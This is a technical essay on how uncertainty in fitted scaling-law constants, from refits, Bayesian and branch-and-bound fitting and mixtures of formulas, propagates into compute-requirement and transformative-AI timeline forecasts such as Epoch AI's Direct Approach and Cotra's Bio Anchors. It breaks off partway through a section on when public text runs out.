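In double descent, a model's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again. A power law can't rise, whatever its constants, so MCMC produced posteriors that were narrow and wrong. The gap of 13.4 between the first and last columns means the network assigned the results a density several hundred thousand times higher at a typical point. The example is extreme, since Hoffmann and colleagues didn't report anything like this in their runs, but a milder bend in the curve beyond the range of the data would cause the same kind of failure.

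Lee and colleagues' own method is a prior-data fitted network. They wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves, and its rules are the prior. The program picks between two formulas, adds as many as three breaks where the slope changes, and sometimes lets a section of the curve rise. They trained a transformer on 1.6 million of these curves to predict the later part of each from the earlier part. Given a real curve, the trained network produces an approximate posterior prediction in one step, without a random walk.

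This makes complicated priors practical, because the researcher only has to generate curves, not write down their probability. The choice of prior still affects the results. Allowing breaks raised the score on the ColPret curves from 2.23 to 2.74 but lowered it on the other language tasks from 2.92 to 2.82. On machine translation, where the curves are simple, MCMC with a single well-chosen formula scored 3.09 and the network scored 2.80.

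The prior has a serious gap for forecasting transformative AI because if an artificial curve is falling at the point where the network has to start predicting, it never has another break. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because future breaks would be too hard to predict, and allowing for them would lead to excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. That is sensible for their tests, but a forecaster who extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond the fitted runs needs to allow for the trend to change on the way.

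The network's output is also a distribution over future performance, not over the five constants. A forecaster could use it directly by finding where the predicted curves reach the target, but couldn't put it into the frontier formula.

### How often have such intervals been right?

An 80% interval should contain the actual result about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues' log scores don't measure how often intervals contain the result, because each score depends on both how accurate the prediction was and how well its width was chosen.

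Two later papers give ranges for predicted benchmark scores and report how often the actual scores fell within them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses neural networks to predict a model's accuracy on benchmark tasks from the beginning of its training run. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of the actual accuracies. It contained 77.6% for the main network and 74.6% for a variant, so both were slightly overconfident. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% intervals for benchmark scores on two public leaderboards, and reports that nearly all of them contained the observed scores. Most of the intervals were narrow, but those for the benchmarks GPQA and MuSR were wide.

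These results are encouraging, but they concern benchmark scores, not loss. Most of the width of the leaderboard intervals also comes from variation between models, and little comes from errors in the estimated constants. Their good coverage therefore doesn't show that estimates of the uncertainty in the constants are accurate.

A forecaster can run a more relevant check by leaving out the largest runs, fitting the law to the rest, and counting how often the intervals contain the held-out losses. Zhao and Ren recommend testing on held-out scales and repeating runs from different random starts. They also suggest looking for trends in the errors that would reveal a changing slope or floor. Testing on held-out runs could show that an interval is already too narrow one or two orders of magnitude beyond the fit, but nobody can check an interval at 10³² FLOP, because no training run that large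 exists.

### Every fit that is nearly as good

The methods so far start from a best fit or from a random walk around one. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ask how much two scaling laws can differ while fitting the runs almost equally well. They call this ambiguity the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for many different models describing the same data about equally well.

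Answering this requires knowing how good the best possible fit is. The usual procedure starts a local search from many points and keeps the best result, but the search can't show whether a better fit exists elsewhere. Mlodozeniec and Frei replace it with a branch-and-bound search, which starts from a box that contains every set of constants they allow. It works as follows:

1. The program calculates a lower limit on the fitting error of every law in the box.
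2. If that limit is worse than the best fit found so far, the program discards the whole box.
3. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half.
4. It stops when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining limit.

The limit in the first step comes from rewriting the law in terms of the penalty at a reference size. Mlodozeniec and Frei use the smallest model in the data as the reference, so the size penalty becomes

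A/N^α = P·r^s, with r = e^(−α) and s = ln(N/N_min)

They rewrite the data penalty in the same way. Since s is never negative for a run in the data, raising E, P or r can only raise the predicted loss. The box's lowest corner therefore gives the lowest prediction for every run, and its highest corner the highest. If a run's actual loss lies outside that range, every law in the box misses it by at least the distance to its nearer end. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable errors gives the limit.

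Mlodozeniec and Frei prove that this search finishes with an answer within the chosen tolerance of the best fit in the starting box. One extension of the method covers the whole region of near-optimal constants with small boxes, and another finds the highest and lowest loss that any near-optimal law predicts at a chosen scale.

They applied the fitting search to four sets of real training runs:

| Training runs | Number | Compute range (FLOP) |
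|---|---|---|
| Apple, on the DCLM web-text dataset | 149 | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² |
| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, read from figures | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Meta's Llama 3, read from figures | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² |

The usual procedure, with 3,125 starting points, gave fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs a search from 32 points found a better fit than the search from 3,125. Czech and colleagues' shortcut solves for E, A and B directly once α and β are fixed. It doesn't remove this problem for the Hoffmann fit, because it works with squared errors in the loss and Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss on logarithms.

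For each set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for the highest and lowest predictions among all laws that fit at least as well as the one from the usual procedure. They extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the extreme laws by a factor of 14 to 146. Proving that no law with five constants gave a more extreme prediction would have taken too much computing, so they used a local search. The true ranges are therefore at least this wide.

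Those factors are alarming for an extrapolation of only two and a half orders of magnitude, but they aren't confidence intervals. A fit counted as acceptable if its error was no higher than the one the usual procedure reached. If the errors are roughly normal, a fit with an error 180% above the minimum has a log likelihood more than 40 points below the best, even with only 81 runs. A 95% region for five constants includes only fits within about 5.5 points of the best. Where the cutoff is that high, the envelope includes laws that are clearly inconsistent with the data, whereas a fit only 2% above the minimum would be plausible. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that their ranges combine poor optimisation with real ambiguity in the data.

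Their synthetic example uses ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, generated with 2% noise from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. They fitted a single power law with a floor to these losses. Two of the fits had errors within 0.12% of each other, and both were certified by the search to be within 1% of the best possible. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed for the same loss. The certified range for the loss was 0.12 to 0.24.

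No statistical test on ten points could distinguish those two laws. But Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the curve to allow several good fits, and a real set of a hundred or more runs should narrow the choice. All these factors compare laws at the same total loss, so they include differences in E. The Direct Approach sets its target as a distance above E, so the factors don't apply to it directly.

An envelope shows which predictions the runs allow, but not how probable each is. A forecaster could use its ends as stress tests, or assign probabilities to the laws inside it, which would require a likelihood and a prior. The method also takes the formula and the observed losses as given. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that each loss comes from a single run with one random start, and that another start could change the best law and the set of near-optimal ones.

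The result also matters for the bootstrap, because refits that all start in one region could miss any good fits in other, separate regions. This could affect the bootstrap by Besiroglu and colleagues, who ran their 4,000 refits without the grid of starting points because their optimiser came very close to the minimum without it. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), which Mlodozeniec and Frei cite, addresses this problem with an approximate posterior that covers several separate regions.

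### A mixture of datasets and formulas

A mixture includes some of the structural uncertainty that the other methods leave out. The forecaster collects several sets of training runs, fits several formulas to each, and gives every combination a weight. For each draw, the forecaster randomly picks a combination according to the weights, then takes a complete set of constants from that combination's bootstrap or posterior. The forecaster should calculate a requirement from each draw before combining anything, because an α of 0.35 can mean different things in different formulas, which makes averaging the constants meaningless.

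Bryant and Liu's refits could supply much of the material for such a distribution. They fitted six formulas to each of five published sets of language-model runs. The table gives the typical error of three of these formulas, as a percentage of the loss, in predicting the runs with the most compute. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula adjusts the Hoffmann law for repeated text, and M4 puts an upper limit on the loss.

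| Training runs | Number of data points | Hoffmann law | Muennighoff formula | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 245 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 232 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 35 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Porian and colleagues | 238 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Farseer | 400 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 10.4 |

A forecaster could use errors like these to set the weights, and M4 would then get little weight. The Hoffmann law and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula are too close for such a short extrapolation to show which one to trust at 10³² FLOP.

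If formulas are weighted by their likelihood, one formula usually gets almost all the weight once there are a few hundred runs, because differences in log likelihood grow with the number of runs. That would be right if one of the formulas were exactly true, but if all of them are approximations, it gives the forecaster false confidence in whichever one fits the existing runs best.

The weights on the datasets can matter even more. Text models have given values of γ of 0.10 in Porian and colleagues' tuned runs, 0.178 in the Hoffmann refit and 0.21 in Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer transformers. With equal weights, the mixture of these three values has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the forecaster gives the Hoffmann refit 80% and the other two 10% each, because they come from small models, it falls to about 0.03. Both standard deviations are several times the sampling error of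 0.007 and wider than the interactive model's 0.018. The data don't determine which weights are right, so the forecaster should report how the result changes with them.

Some formulas also change the kind of answer a forecaster gets. Bryant and Liu propose

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^μ/D^δ

Here T is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats, and D is the number of unique tokens. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The last term of h penalizes overfitting and grows with model size but shrinks with the supply of unique text. When that supply is large and h is small, the formula behaves like the Hoffmann law. Bryant and Liu report that the formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, though they designed both the formula and the tests.

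With a fixed supply of text, the lowest loss this formula allows is above E, however much compute the developer uses. A draw of the constants may therefore imply that no amount of compute can reach a demanding target. The forecaster then has to either model the future supply of text as well or count those draws as cases where this route never leads to transformative AI.

Even a wide mixture covers only the datasets, training methods and formulas that somebody has already tried. To allow for future methods, the forecaster has to widen the distribution by judgement.

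## How much does the choice change the spread of the forecast?

In the Direct Approach, replacing fixed constants with the interactive model's distributions widens the middle 80% range of compute requirements by about a fifth, nearly all of it at the high end. The sampling uncertainty in the 2024 refit adds almost no width. These results come from new calculations, shown below, that use the published constants and distributions.

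### From constants to a compute requirement

With the median k-performance of about 21,000 tokens and the median slowdown factor of 53, the target reducible loss is

r = 1.76 × 53/21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats

The compute requirement is 6·(K/r)^(1/γ), so each set of constants enters the calculation through two numbers, K and 1/γ.

| Constants | K | 1/γ | Compute requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 814 | 6.46 | 10^34.8 |
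| The same, with exponents rounded to 0.34 and 0.28 | 814 | 6.51 | 10^35.1 |
| 2024 refit, 240 runs | 1,968 | 5.61 | 10^32.5 |
| 2024 refit, five odd runs put back | 3,827 | 5.11 | 10^31.1 |

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the requirement by 2.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 200. Restoring the five runs they dropped lowers it by another 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The steeper exponents alone would have lowered the compute estimate by 4.5 orders of magnitude, but the larger K raises it by 2.1. A forecaster who used the new exponents with the old A and B would get 10^30.3 FLOP, which is more than 100 times too low.

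Under the original constants, changing either k or s by a factor of 2.3 would also produce a change of 2.3 orders of magnitude. That factor is well inside the range Barnett and Besiroglu allowed, since the 85th percentile of k is nearly seven times its median. The refit therefore matters about as much as a modest disagreement over how long a convincing text has to be.

### How far an error in each constant carries

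At the target loss, the original constants call for a compute-optimal model with N = 10^15.6 parameters and D = 10^18.4 tokens. These two numbers determine how strongly the requirement reacts to each constant:

Δlog₁₀C = (Δlog₁₀A − log₁₀N·Δα)/α + (Δlog₁₀B − log₁₀D·Δβ)/β

The formula holds for small changes. The loss is flat near the best split, so a small change in α affects it almost entirely through the size penalty at the old N. That penalty is a share β/(α+β) of the reducible loss, and offsetting a 1% change in reducible loss changes the compute needed by about 1/γ %. Multiplying that share by 1/γ gives 1/α. The same steps for the data penalty give 1/β.

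Putting in the interactive model's standard deviations shows which constants matter:

- **α**, with a standard deviation of 0.05, moves the requirement by 15.6 × 0.05/0.339 = 2.3 orders of magnitude.
- **β**, also with 0.05, moves it by 18.4 × 0.05/0.285 = 3.2.
- **A and B**, with 25 each, move it by less than 0.1 each.

Because Epoch AI appears to draw the constants independently, their errors partly cancel: a draw with an unusually low α will often have an ordinary or high β. Their variances add, which means that their standard deviations add in quadrature:

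√(2.3² + 3.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 4.0

The same rule combines this with the 6.9 orders of magnitude from k and s:

√(6.9² + 4.0²) ≈ 8.0

An extra source of uncertainty more than half as large as the existing one therefore widens the total by only about 15%.

### Why the upper tail is long

The formula for small changes understates the effect because the exponents vary by more than a little. The algebra for the frontier exponent simplifies to

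1/γ = 1/α + 1/β

The reciprocal of an exponent grows without limit as the exponent falls towards zero, but shrinks only slowly as the exponent rises. The table shows by how many orders of magnitude the compute requirement changes when one exponent changes and the other constants stay at their original values.

| Change in the exponent | Effect if α changes | Effect if β changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations lower (−0.10) | +6.5 | +9.9 |
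| One standard deviation lower (−0.05) | +2.7 | +3.9 |
| One standard deviation higher (+0.05) | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Two standard deviations higher (+0.10) | −3.6 | −4.8 |

A draw of β below its central value can raise the requirement twice as much as a draw equally far above lowers it. Accounting for this asymmetry increases the standard deviation due to the constants alone from 4.0 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Each draw of the constants also changes how strongly k and s affect the requirement. The total standard deviation is about 8.5 orders of magnitude, 23% more than with fixed constants. The range containing the middle 80% of requirements widens by only 20%, because extreme draws affect the standard deviation more.

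### Independent draws, correlated draws and other laws

Much of the spread of 4.5 orders of magnitude from the constants comes from draws that contradict the training runs. The formula multiplies an error in α by log₁₀N, the distance in orders of magnitude from a one-parameter model. But the runs show roughly what the penalties are at about a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. If A and B adjust to keep the penalties fixed there, an error in α acts only over the distance from a billion parameters to 10^15.6, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude instead of 15.6. For β, the distance falls from 18.4 to 8.1. With the same standard deviations of 0.05, the spread drops to about 2.0 orders of magnitude.

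The refit's standard errors for α and β are smaller, at about 0.02 each. Applying them over the distance from the runs to the refit's own target gives

√((6.3 × 0.02/0.348)² + (6.1 × 0.02/0.366)²) ≈ 0.5

This assumes that the penalties at the reference point are known exactly and that the errors in α and β are independent, neither of which is quite true. E has a standard error of 0.03, which is about 4% of the reducible loss at the reference point and moves the requirement by about 0.1 orders of magnitude. Fits with a higher E also tend to have steeper exponents, so these errors can add up instead of cancelling. If all the errors moved together, the result would be 0.8. A forecaster who ignored the correlations and drew each constant separately, using the same standard errors, would get about 1.5.

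Structural uncertainty is harder to measure, but the range of γ in other studies of text gives some idea of its size. Suppose three laws have the refit's reducible loss of 0.74 nats at 10²⁰ FLOP, but have γ values of 0.10, 0.178 and 0.21. The middle value is the refit's, and the other two come from small models. The laws reach the target at 10^42.2, 10^32.5 and 10^30.6 FLOP, respectively. The standard deviation of the mixture is 3.0 orders of magnitude if the refit gets 80% of the weight and the others get 10% each, and 5.1 if all three get equal weight.

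The next table compares all of these with the uncertainty from k and s, which is 6.9 orders of magnitude under the original constants and 6.0 under the refit.

| Treatment of the constants | Standard deviation from the constants alone | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive model's independent normals | 4.5 | 23% |
| Same exponents, with A and B tied to the runs | 2.0 | 8% |
| Refit's standard errors, drawn separately | 1.5 | 3% |
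| Refit's sampling uncertainty, correlations kept | 0.5 | under 1% |
| Mixture of three laws, 80% on the refit | 3.0 | 20% |
| Mixture of three laws, equal weights | 5.1 | over 50% |

Carefully modeling sampling uncertainty is hardly worth the effort for the Direct Approach, because it changes the forecast's total spread too little for a forecaster to notice. The interactive model's distributions incorrectly describe Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, but they happen to widen the forecast by about as much as a mixture that gives most of its weight to the refit. The forecast becomes much wider only if the forecaster gives substantial weight to the small-model studies.

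These percentages are small because the uncertainty about k and s is large. If Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed experiment determined s exactly, uncertainty about k alone would leave a spread of 5.2 orders of magnitude in the requirement, and the interactive model's constants would widen that spread by about 36%. If both k and s were known, all the remaining spread would come from the constants.

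### What the update for no TAI so far removes

The next table shows how the distribution of requirements changes with Epoch AI's two adjustments, first with the original constants fixed and then with the interactive model's standard deviations around them. Each cell gives the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile as powers of ten. These values come from numerical integration and could be off by about 0.2.

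| Stage | Constants fixed | Constants sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 25.9, 34.8, 43.6 | 25.5, 35.2, 46.7 |
| After the update for no TAI so far | 29.1, 35.8, 44.1 | 29.0, 36.7, 47.5 |
| After scaling by 5/7 around 10²⁵ | 27.9, 32.7, 38.7 | 27.9, 33.3, 41.1 |

Before the update, sampling the constants lowers the 10th percentile by 0.4 orders of magnitude and raises the 90th by 3.1. After the update, the 10th percentile is practically the same with or without sampling, at 10²⁹ FLOP. The update rules out most of the low draws that sampling added but leaves the high ones, because the failure of a 10²⁵ FLOP run to produce TAI is no evidence against a requirement of 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

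Sampling the constants makes the forecast later as well as wider. The median rises by 0.9 orders of magnitude after the update, or 0.6 after the 5/7 scaling, even though every constant's distribution is symmetric around its original value.

This will continue as bigger runs fail to produce TAI. If Epoch AI's list of past runs gained three years at 10²⁶ FLOP, the chance of having seen no TAI would fall from 68% to 15% for a requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP, and from 95% to 79% for 10³⁰. For 10⁴⁰, it would stay very close to 100%. Bigger runs without TAI would therefore remove probability from the early part of the forecast and leave the later part, where the constants matter most.

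### From orders of magnitude to years

A forecaster needs growth rates to convert a compute requirement into a date. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives Epoch's estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed about threefold a year. Together, they multiply effective compute by twelve each year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. These rates cover the years up to OpenAI's o1 model of late 2024, so a forecaster working in late 2026 should look for newer ones.

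At that pace, the refit's shift of 2.3 orders of magnitude equals about two years of growth, and the 0.5 from sampling uncertainty about six months. But growth this fast can't last, because much of it comes from spending. Epoch AI's median estimate of the spending limit is about 0.14% of gross world product. That was about $165 billion in 2023, or 2,700 times Epoch's estimate of the cost of that year's largest training run. Its median estimate of the limit on algorithmic progress is 5.2 orders of magnitude beyond the starting point.

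Suppose hardware improves by 30% a year, a rate Epoch AI uses as an example of fast improvement, and the world economy grows by 1.9% a year. Effective compute then grows in three phases.

| Phase | Orders of magnitude a year | Years for one order of magnitude | Years for the refit's 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms all grow | 1.08 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Spending has reached its limit | 0.60 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
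| Algorithms have reached theirs too | 0.12 | 8.2 | 19 |

With the median limits, spending stops growing in about 2030, when effective compute reaches 10^33 FLOP. Algorithmic progress stops at the end of 2033, when effective compute is about 10^35.3 FLOP. These dates only illustrate the mechanism, because in the real model both limits are random and growth slows gradually.

Compute reaches the refit's central requirement of 10^32.5 FLOP in 2029, before the spending limit slows growth, but doesn't reach the original constants' central requirement of 10^34.8 FLOP until 2033, after the slowdown. This makes the gap about three and a half years instead of two.

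Uncertainty about β has a far more lopsided effect. Starting from the original constants, raising β by one standard deviation lowers the requirement to 10^32.0 FLOP and moves the date 4 years earlier, from 2033 to 2029. Lowering β by the same amount raises the requirement to 10^38.7 FLOP, well into the slow phase, and moves the date about 28 years later, to about 2061. Some of this asymmetry comes from the reciprocal 1/β, but most comes from the slowdown in growth.

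### Convergence Analysis's rerun

Convergence Analysis ran the only published test of different constants in May 2024, on its copy of Epoch's Python notebook. It compared the original constants, the refit, and the refit with the five outlier runs put back. The last column shows the interactive model as it stood then, with the original constants.

| Result | Original constants | Refit | Refit with odd runs | Interactive model |
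|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement (FLOP) | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ | 10³³ | Not shown |
| Median year for TAI | 2054 | 2044 | 2040 | 2033 |
| Probability of TAI by 2030 | 10% | 19% | 24% | 42% |
| Probability of TAI by 2050 | 43% | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| Probability of TAI by 2100 | 83% | 89% | 91% | 79% |

The requirements agree well with the arithmetic above. Updating the fixed-constant distributions on the absence of TAI so far gives medians of 10^35.8, 10^33.7 and 10^32.6, which round to the same three values. Some of that agreement may be luck, because Convergence Analysis found that the notebook generates its distribution of requirements differently from the interactive model.

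A drop of two orders of magnitude brings the median forward by ten years. At recent growth rates, the same drop would bring it forward by less than two years. The notebook's median dates fall in the 2040s and 2050s, when spending has presumably slowed.

The refit nearly doubles the probability of TAI by 2030 but adds only six percentage points by 2100. By then, most draws with a reachable requirement have reached it under either set of constants.

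These results show the effect of moving the centre of the distribution more clearly than the effect of changing its spread. Convergence Analysis lists a standard error beside each constant but doesn't explain how the notebook used it. If the notebook drew B from a normal distribution, about 42% of the draws for the fit with the odd runs would be negative. The listed errors for β are also the wrong way round, with 0.05 for the fit without the odd runs and 0.02 for the fit with them. No run in the comparison held the constants fixed.

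Switching from the notebook to the interactive model, with nominally the same constants, changes the median by 21 years, twice the effect of the refit. Convergence Analysis suspects that different values for k and s explain part of the gap. It also warns that its notebook results aren't an updated version of the Direct Approach.

### Changing the judge or the length of text

Convergence Analysis also changed the 10th and 90th percentiles of s and k in the interactive model, where the default median year was 2033. The third column gives the effect on the median compute requirement before Epoch AI's adjustments, calculated with the original constants.

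| Change | New median year | Change in requirement (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2039 | +2.4 |
| Slowdown factor to 2–5 | 2076 | +7.9 |
| k-performance ten times higher | 2057 | +6.5 |

A better judge makes TAI arrive later because the model has to imitate people more closely to pass. The first change moves the requirement by almost exactly as much as the refit does, but in the opposite direction, and delays TAI by six years. The others delay it by 24 and 43 years. Both changes to the slowdown factor also narrow its distribution, so they don't isolate the effect of moving its centre.

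Changes in the other direction had much less effect, and the earliest median year that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. The model updates on the fact that TAI has not arrived yet, which keeps the median from moving much earlier. So if Epoch had put the refitted constants into the interactive model, the date would probably have moved by a few years rather than the ten in the notebook. Convergence Analysis still worried that the result could be an extremely short timeline, since 2033 was already early.

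A LessWrong commenter objected to the post's description of the interactive model's median as "just two decades" earlier than Cotra's. Convergence Analysis replied that reasonable changes to k and s could move the Direct Approach's median by a few decades, so a two-decade gap wasn't as large as it looked. By that standard, the ten-year change from the refit is noticeable but not exceptional.

### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

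Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the growth rates in the interactive model but kept the compute requirement fixed. They used forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts.

| Input or result | Epoch's defaults at the time | Superforecasters | Experts |
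|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending a year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability of TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's cover 80% and the XPT ones cover 90%. The model's output also varies between runs, so Hadshar averaged five runs. Three of roughly fifty runs gave median dates after 2100, and Hadshar excluded them as a probable glitch after consulting Epoch. This much noise would have hidden the effect of changing the constants by half an order of magnitude.

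The superforecasters' inputs moved the median by 29 years, nearly three times as much as the refit moved it in the notebook. Growth in spending contributed most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Errors in the constants also shift the forecast by more years when growth is slow. If hardware again improves by 30% a year, the midpoints of the superforecasters' ranges give total growth of about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the refit's 2.3 orders of magnitude correspond to nearly eight years, compared with three under the defaults.

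With the participants' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts, but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a difference of about 50 percentage points suggests that the participants doubted much more than the growth rates.

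### From 2036 to 2029 with the same constants

The interactive model's default median was 2036 in Hadshar's comparison and 2033 in Convergence Analysis's. It is 2029 on Epoch AI's current page. The page's list of changes includes no revision of the Hoffmann constants in that time, so the seven-year shift must come from other inputs and methods.

In July 2023 Epoch AI added the 5/7 scaling and replaced its staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from computer vision. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small share of runs. In October it raised algorithmic progress from 0.21–0.65 orders of magnitude a year to 0.24–0.78, and spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. At the midpoints, the second change raises the contribution of spending growth from 0.21 orders of magnitude a year to 0.47. Epoch AI had previously followed the trend for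 the very largest training runs, but decided that the trend for all significant runs was a better guide.

A change in January 2024 had the opposite effect. Until then, the charts had shown the distribution conditional on TAI arriving by 2100. Epoch AI dropped that condition, so the distribution now includes runs in which TAI arrives later or never, which lowers the probability of earlier dates.

The current page gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its 10th percentile is 2025, which has now passed, and its 90th is 2084. The median is 2029, 4 years after the 10th percentile and 55 years before the 90th.

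Fixing the constants would probably affect those dates very unevenly. The 10th percentile of the compute requirement would hardly change. The median would fall by about 0.6 orders of magnitude, which makes the date less than a year earlier while growth is fast. The 90th percentile would fall by about 2.4 orders of magnitude, which makes the date some 20 years earlier if spending and algorithms have both reached their limits. The 90th percentile of the date also depends on those limits, which are random, so the true change could be quite different, but most of the change would be in the late tail.

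## What have other AI timeline forecasts done with fitted constants?

Other forecasts also mix distributions with fixed numbers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single numbers for the growth rates. One of those growth rates caused most of its error.

### The data exponent in Bio Anchors

The Direct Approach starts from a target loss, while most of Bio Anchors starts from the size of a model. As Barnett (2022) explains in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra combined six estimates of the compute requirement. One came from the computation a person does while growing up, one from the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, and one from the size of the human genome. The other three, the neural-network anchors, assume a model that does about as much computation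 per second as a human brain. They amount to

C = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second, the equivalent of a second of human thought. D is the number of data points it must learn from, estimated from the model's size using a scaling law. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to get one useful data point. The horizon is short if the model learns from every word it predicts, and long if it learns only from the outcome of a lengthy project.

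Cotra gave H a distribution. In the anchor with the shortest horizons, it ran from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with each order of magnitude equally likely. For data, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a single exponent, with D growing as N^0.8, based largely on Kaplan and colleagues' results. This exponent is closer to their result that data should grow as about N^0.74 to avoid overfitting than to their compute-optimal exponent, which works out to 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37. Cotra changed the exponent to 1 after Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

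In a LessWrong exchange about Bio Anchors, one commenter estimated the effect of varying the exponent from 0.3 to 1.6. He recalled Cotra's median requirement as 10³⁵ FLOP and split it into F = 10¹⁶, H = 10⁵ and D = 10¹⁴, with about as many parameters as data points. By his mental arithmetic, D would fall to about 10⁷ with an exponent of 0.3 and rise to about 10²⁴ with an exponent of 1.6. He called this a spread of about 15 orders of magnitude, but his figures differ by 17.

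That overstates the effect. As with α and β in the Hoffmann law, an error in the exponent acts only over the distance from the experiments. If they fix the amount of data at a billion parameters, that distance is five orders of magnitude, from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ parameters:

change in log₁₀D = 5 × (new exponent − old exponent)

Lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.3 removes 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.6 adds 4, so the whole range covers 6.5. Later fits to text narrow this to a little over two orders of magnitude. They put a between 0.46 and 0.58, and under compute-optimal training D grows as N^((1−a)/a). These fits therefore give exponents between about 0.7 and 1.2, a range that includes Cotra's original 0.8.

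The other person in the exchange still thought for theoretical reasons that the exponent was probably 1, and he worried more about the horizon length, H. Measuring H would mean fitting a scaling law to the task itself, which takes many experiments and careful tuning, and he noted that even OpenAI had made mistakes in fitting its own scaling laws. Estimating H from the length of the task probably gives too high a number, because somebody learning to run a company, for example, gets most of their feedback long before the company succeeds or fails. But nobody knows how to divide such a task into its shorter lessons. He therefore favoured a broad distribution over H that leaned towards short horizons.

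### Longer or shorter timelines?

Cotra counted the Hoffmann result as a reason for longer timelines, but some readers thought it should shorten them. The direction of the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed.

Cotra held the model's size fixed, so a higher exponent for how data requirements grow with parameters means more training compute. If exponents of 0.8 and 1 give the same data requirement at a billion parameters, a model with 10¹⁴ parameters needs ten times as much data and compute under an exponent of 1. One LessWrong commenter objected that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only bring transformative AI closer.

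The objection is right if the forecaster fixes a loss instead of a model size. Under the original Hoffmann constants, the best split of compute reaches Gopher's predicted loss of 1.97 with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of what Gopher's training took. The same paper therefore raises the compute requirement by one order of magnitude when a forecast fixes model size and lowers it by half an order of magnitude when it fixes loss.

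The case for fixing the size depends on the brain being a good guide to how large a model has to be. A commenter on Cotra's update argued that it isn't, because an animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more per second. Both have drawbacks, so evolution may have made brains much larger than they would need to be with plentiful data. A much smaller model trained on more text might then match a person. Another reader replied that evolution might count as training, in which case the brain has had an enormous amount of data and evolution restricted its size instead. A third thought the genome was far too small to pass on much information from that training.

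Another LessWrong argument for shorter timelines used the analogy of a runner who reaches halfway in an hour and a half with untied shoelaces. Learning about the shoelaces should make us expect a faster second half, since she may tie them. Language models have a similarly obvious weakness to fix, because they use data much less efficiently than people do. The reply was that everybody knows how to tie shoelaces, while researchers still have to find a way for models to learn from less data. Nobody knows when they will, and research can stall for a long time. That reply seems right to me about dates, because a forecaster can know that an improvement is possible without knowing when it will come.

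### When would public text run out?

The Hoffmann ratio also affects forecasts of when developers will run short of text. Another commenter on Cotra's update cited the blogger Nostalgebraist's estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens are publicly available, and pointed out that the median transformative model in Bio Anchors needs 22 trillion data points, about seven times as many.

Let R be the best number of tokens per parameter. A stock of D tokens is enough for a model with D/R parameters, so the largest compute-optimal run that doesn't repeat text uses

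C = 6·D²/R

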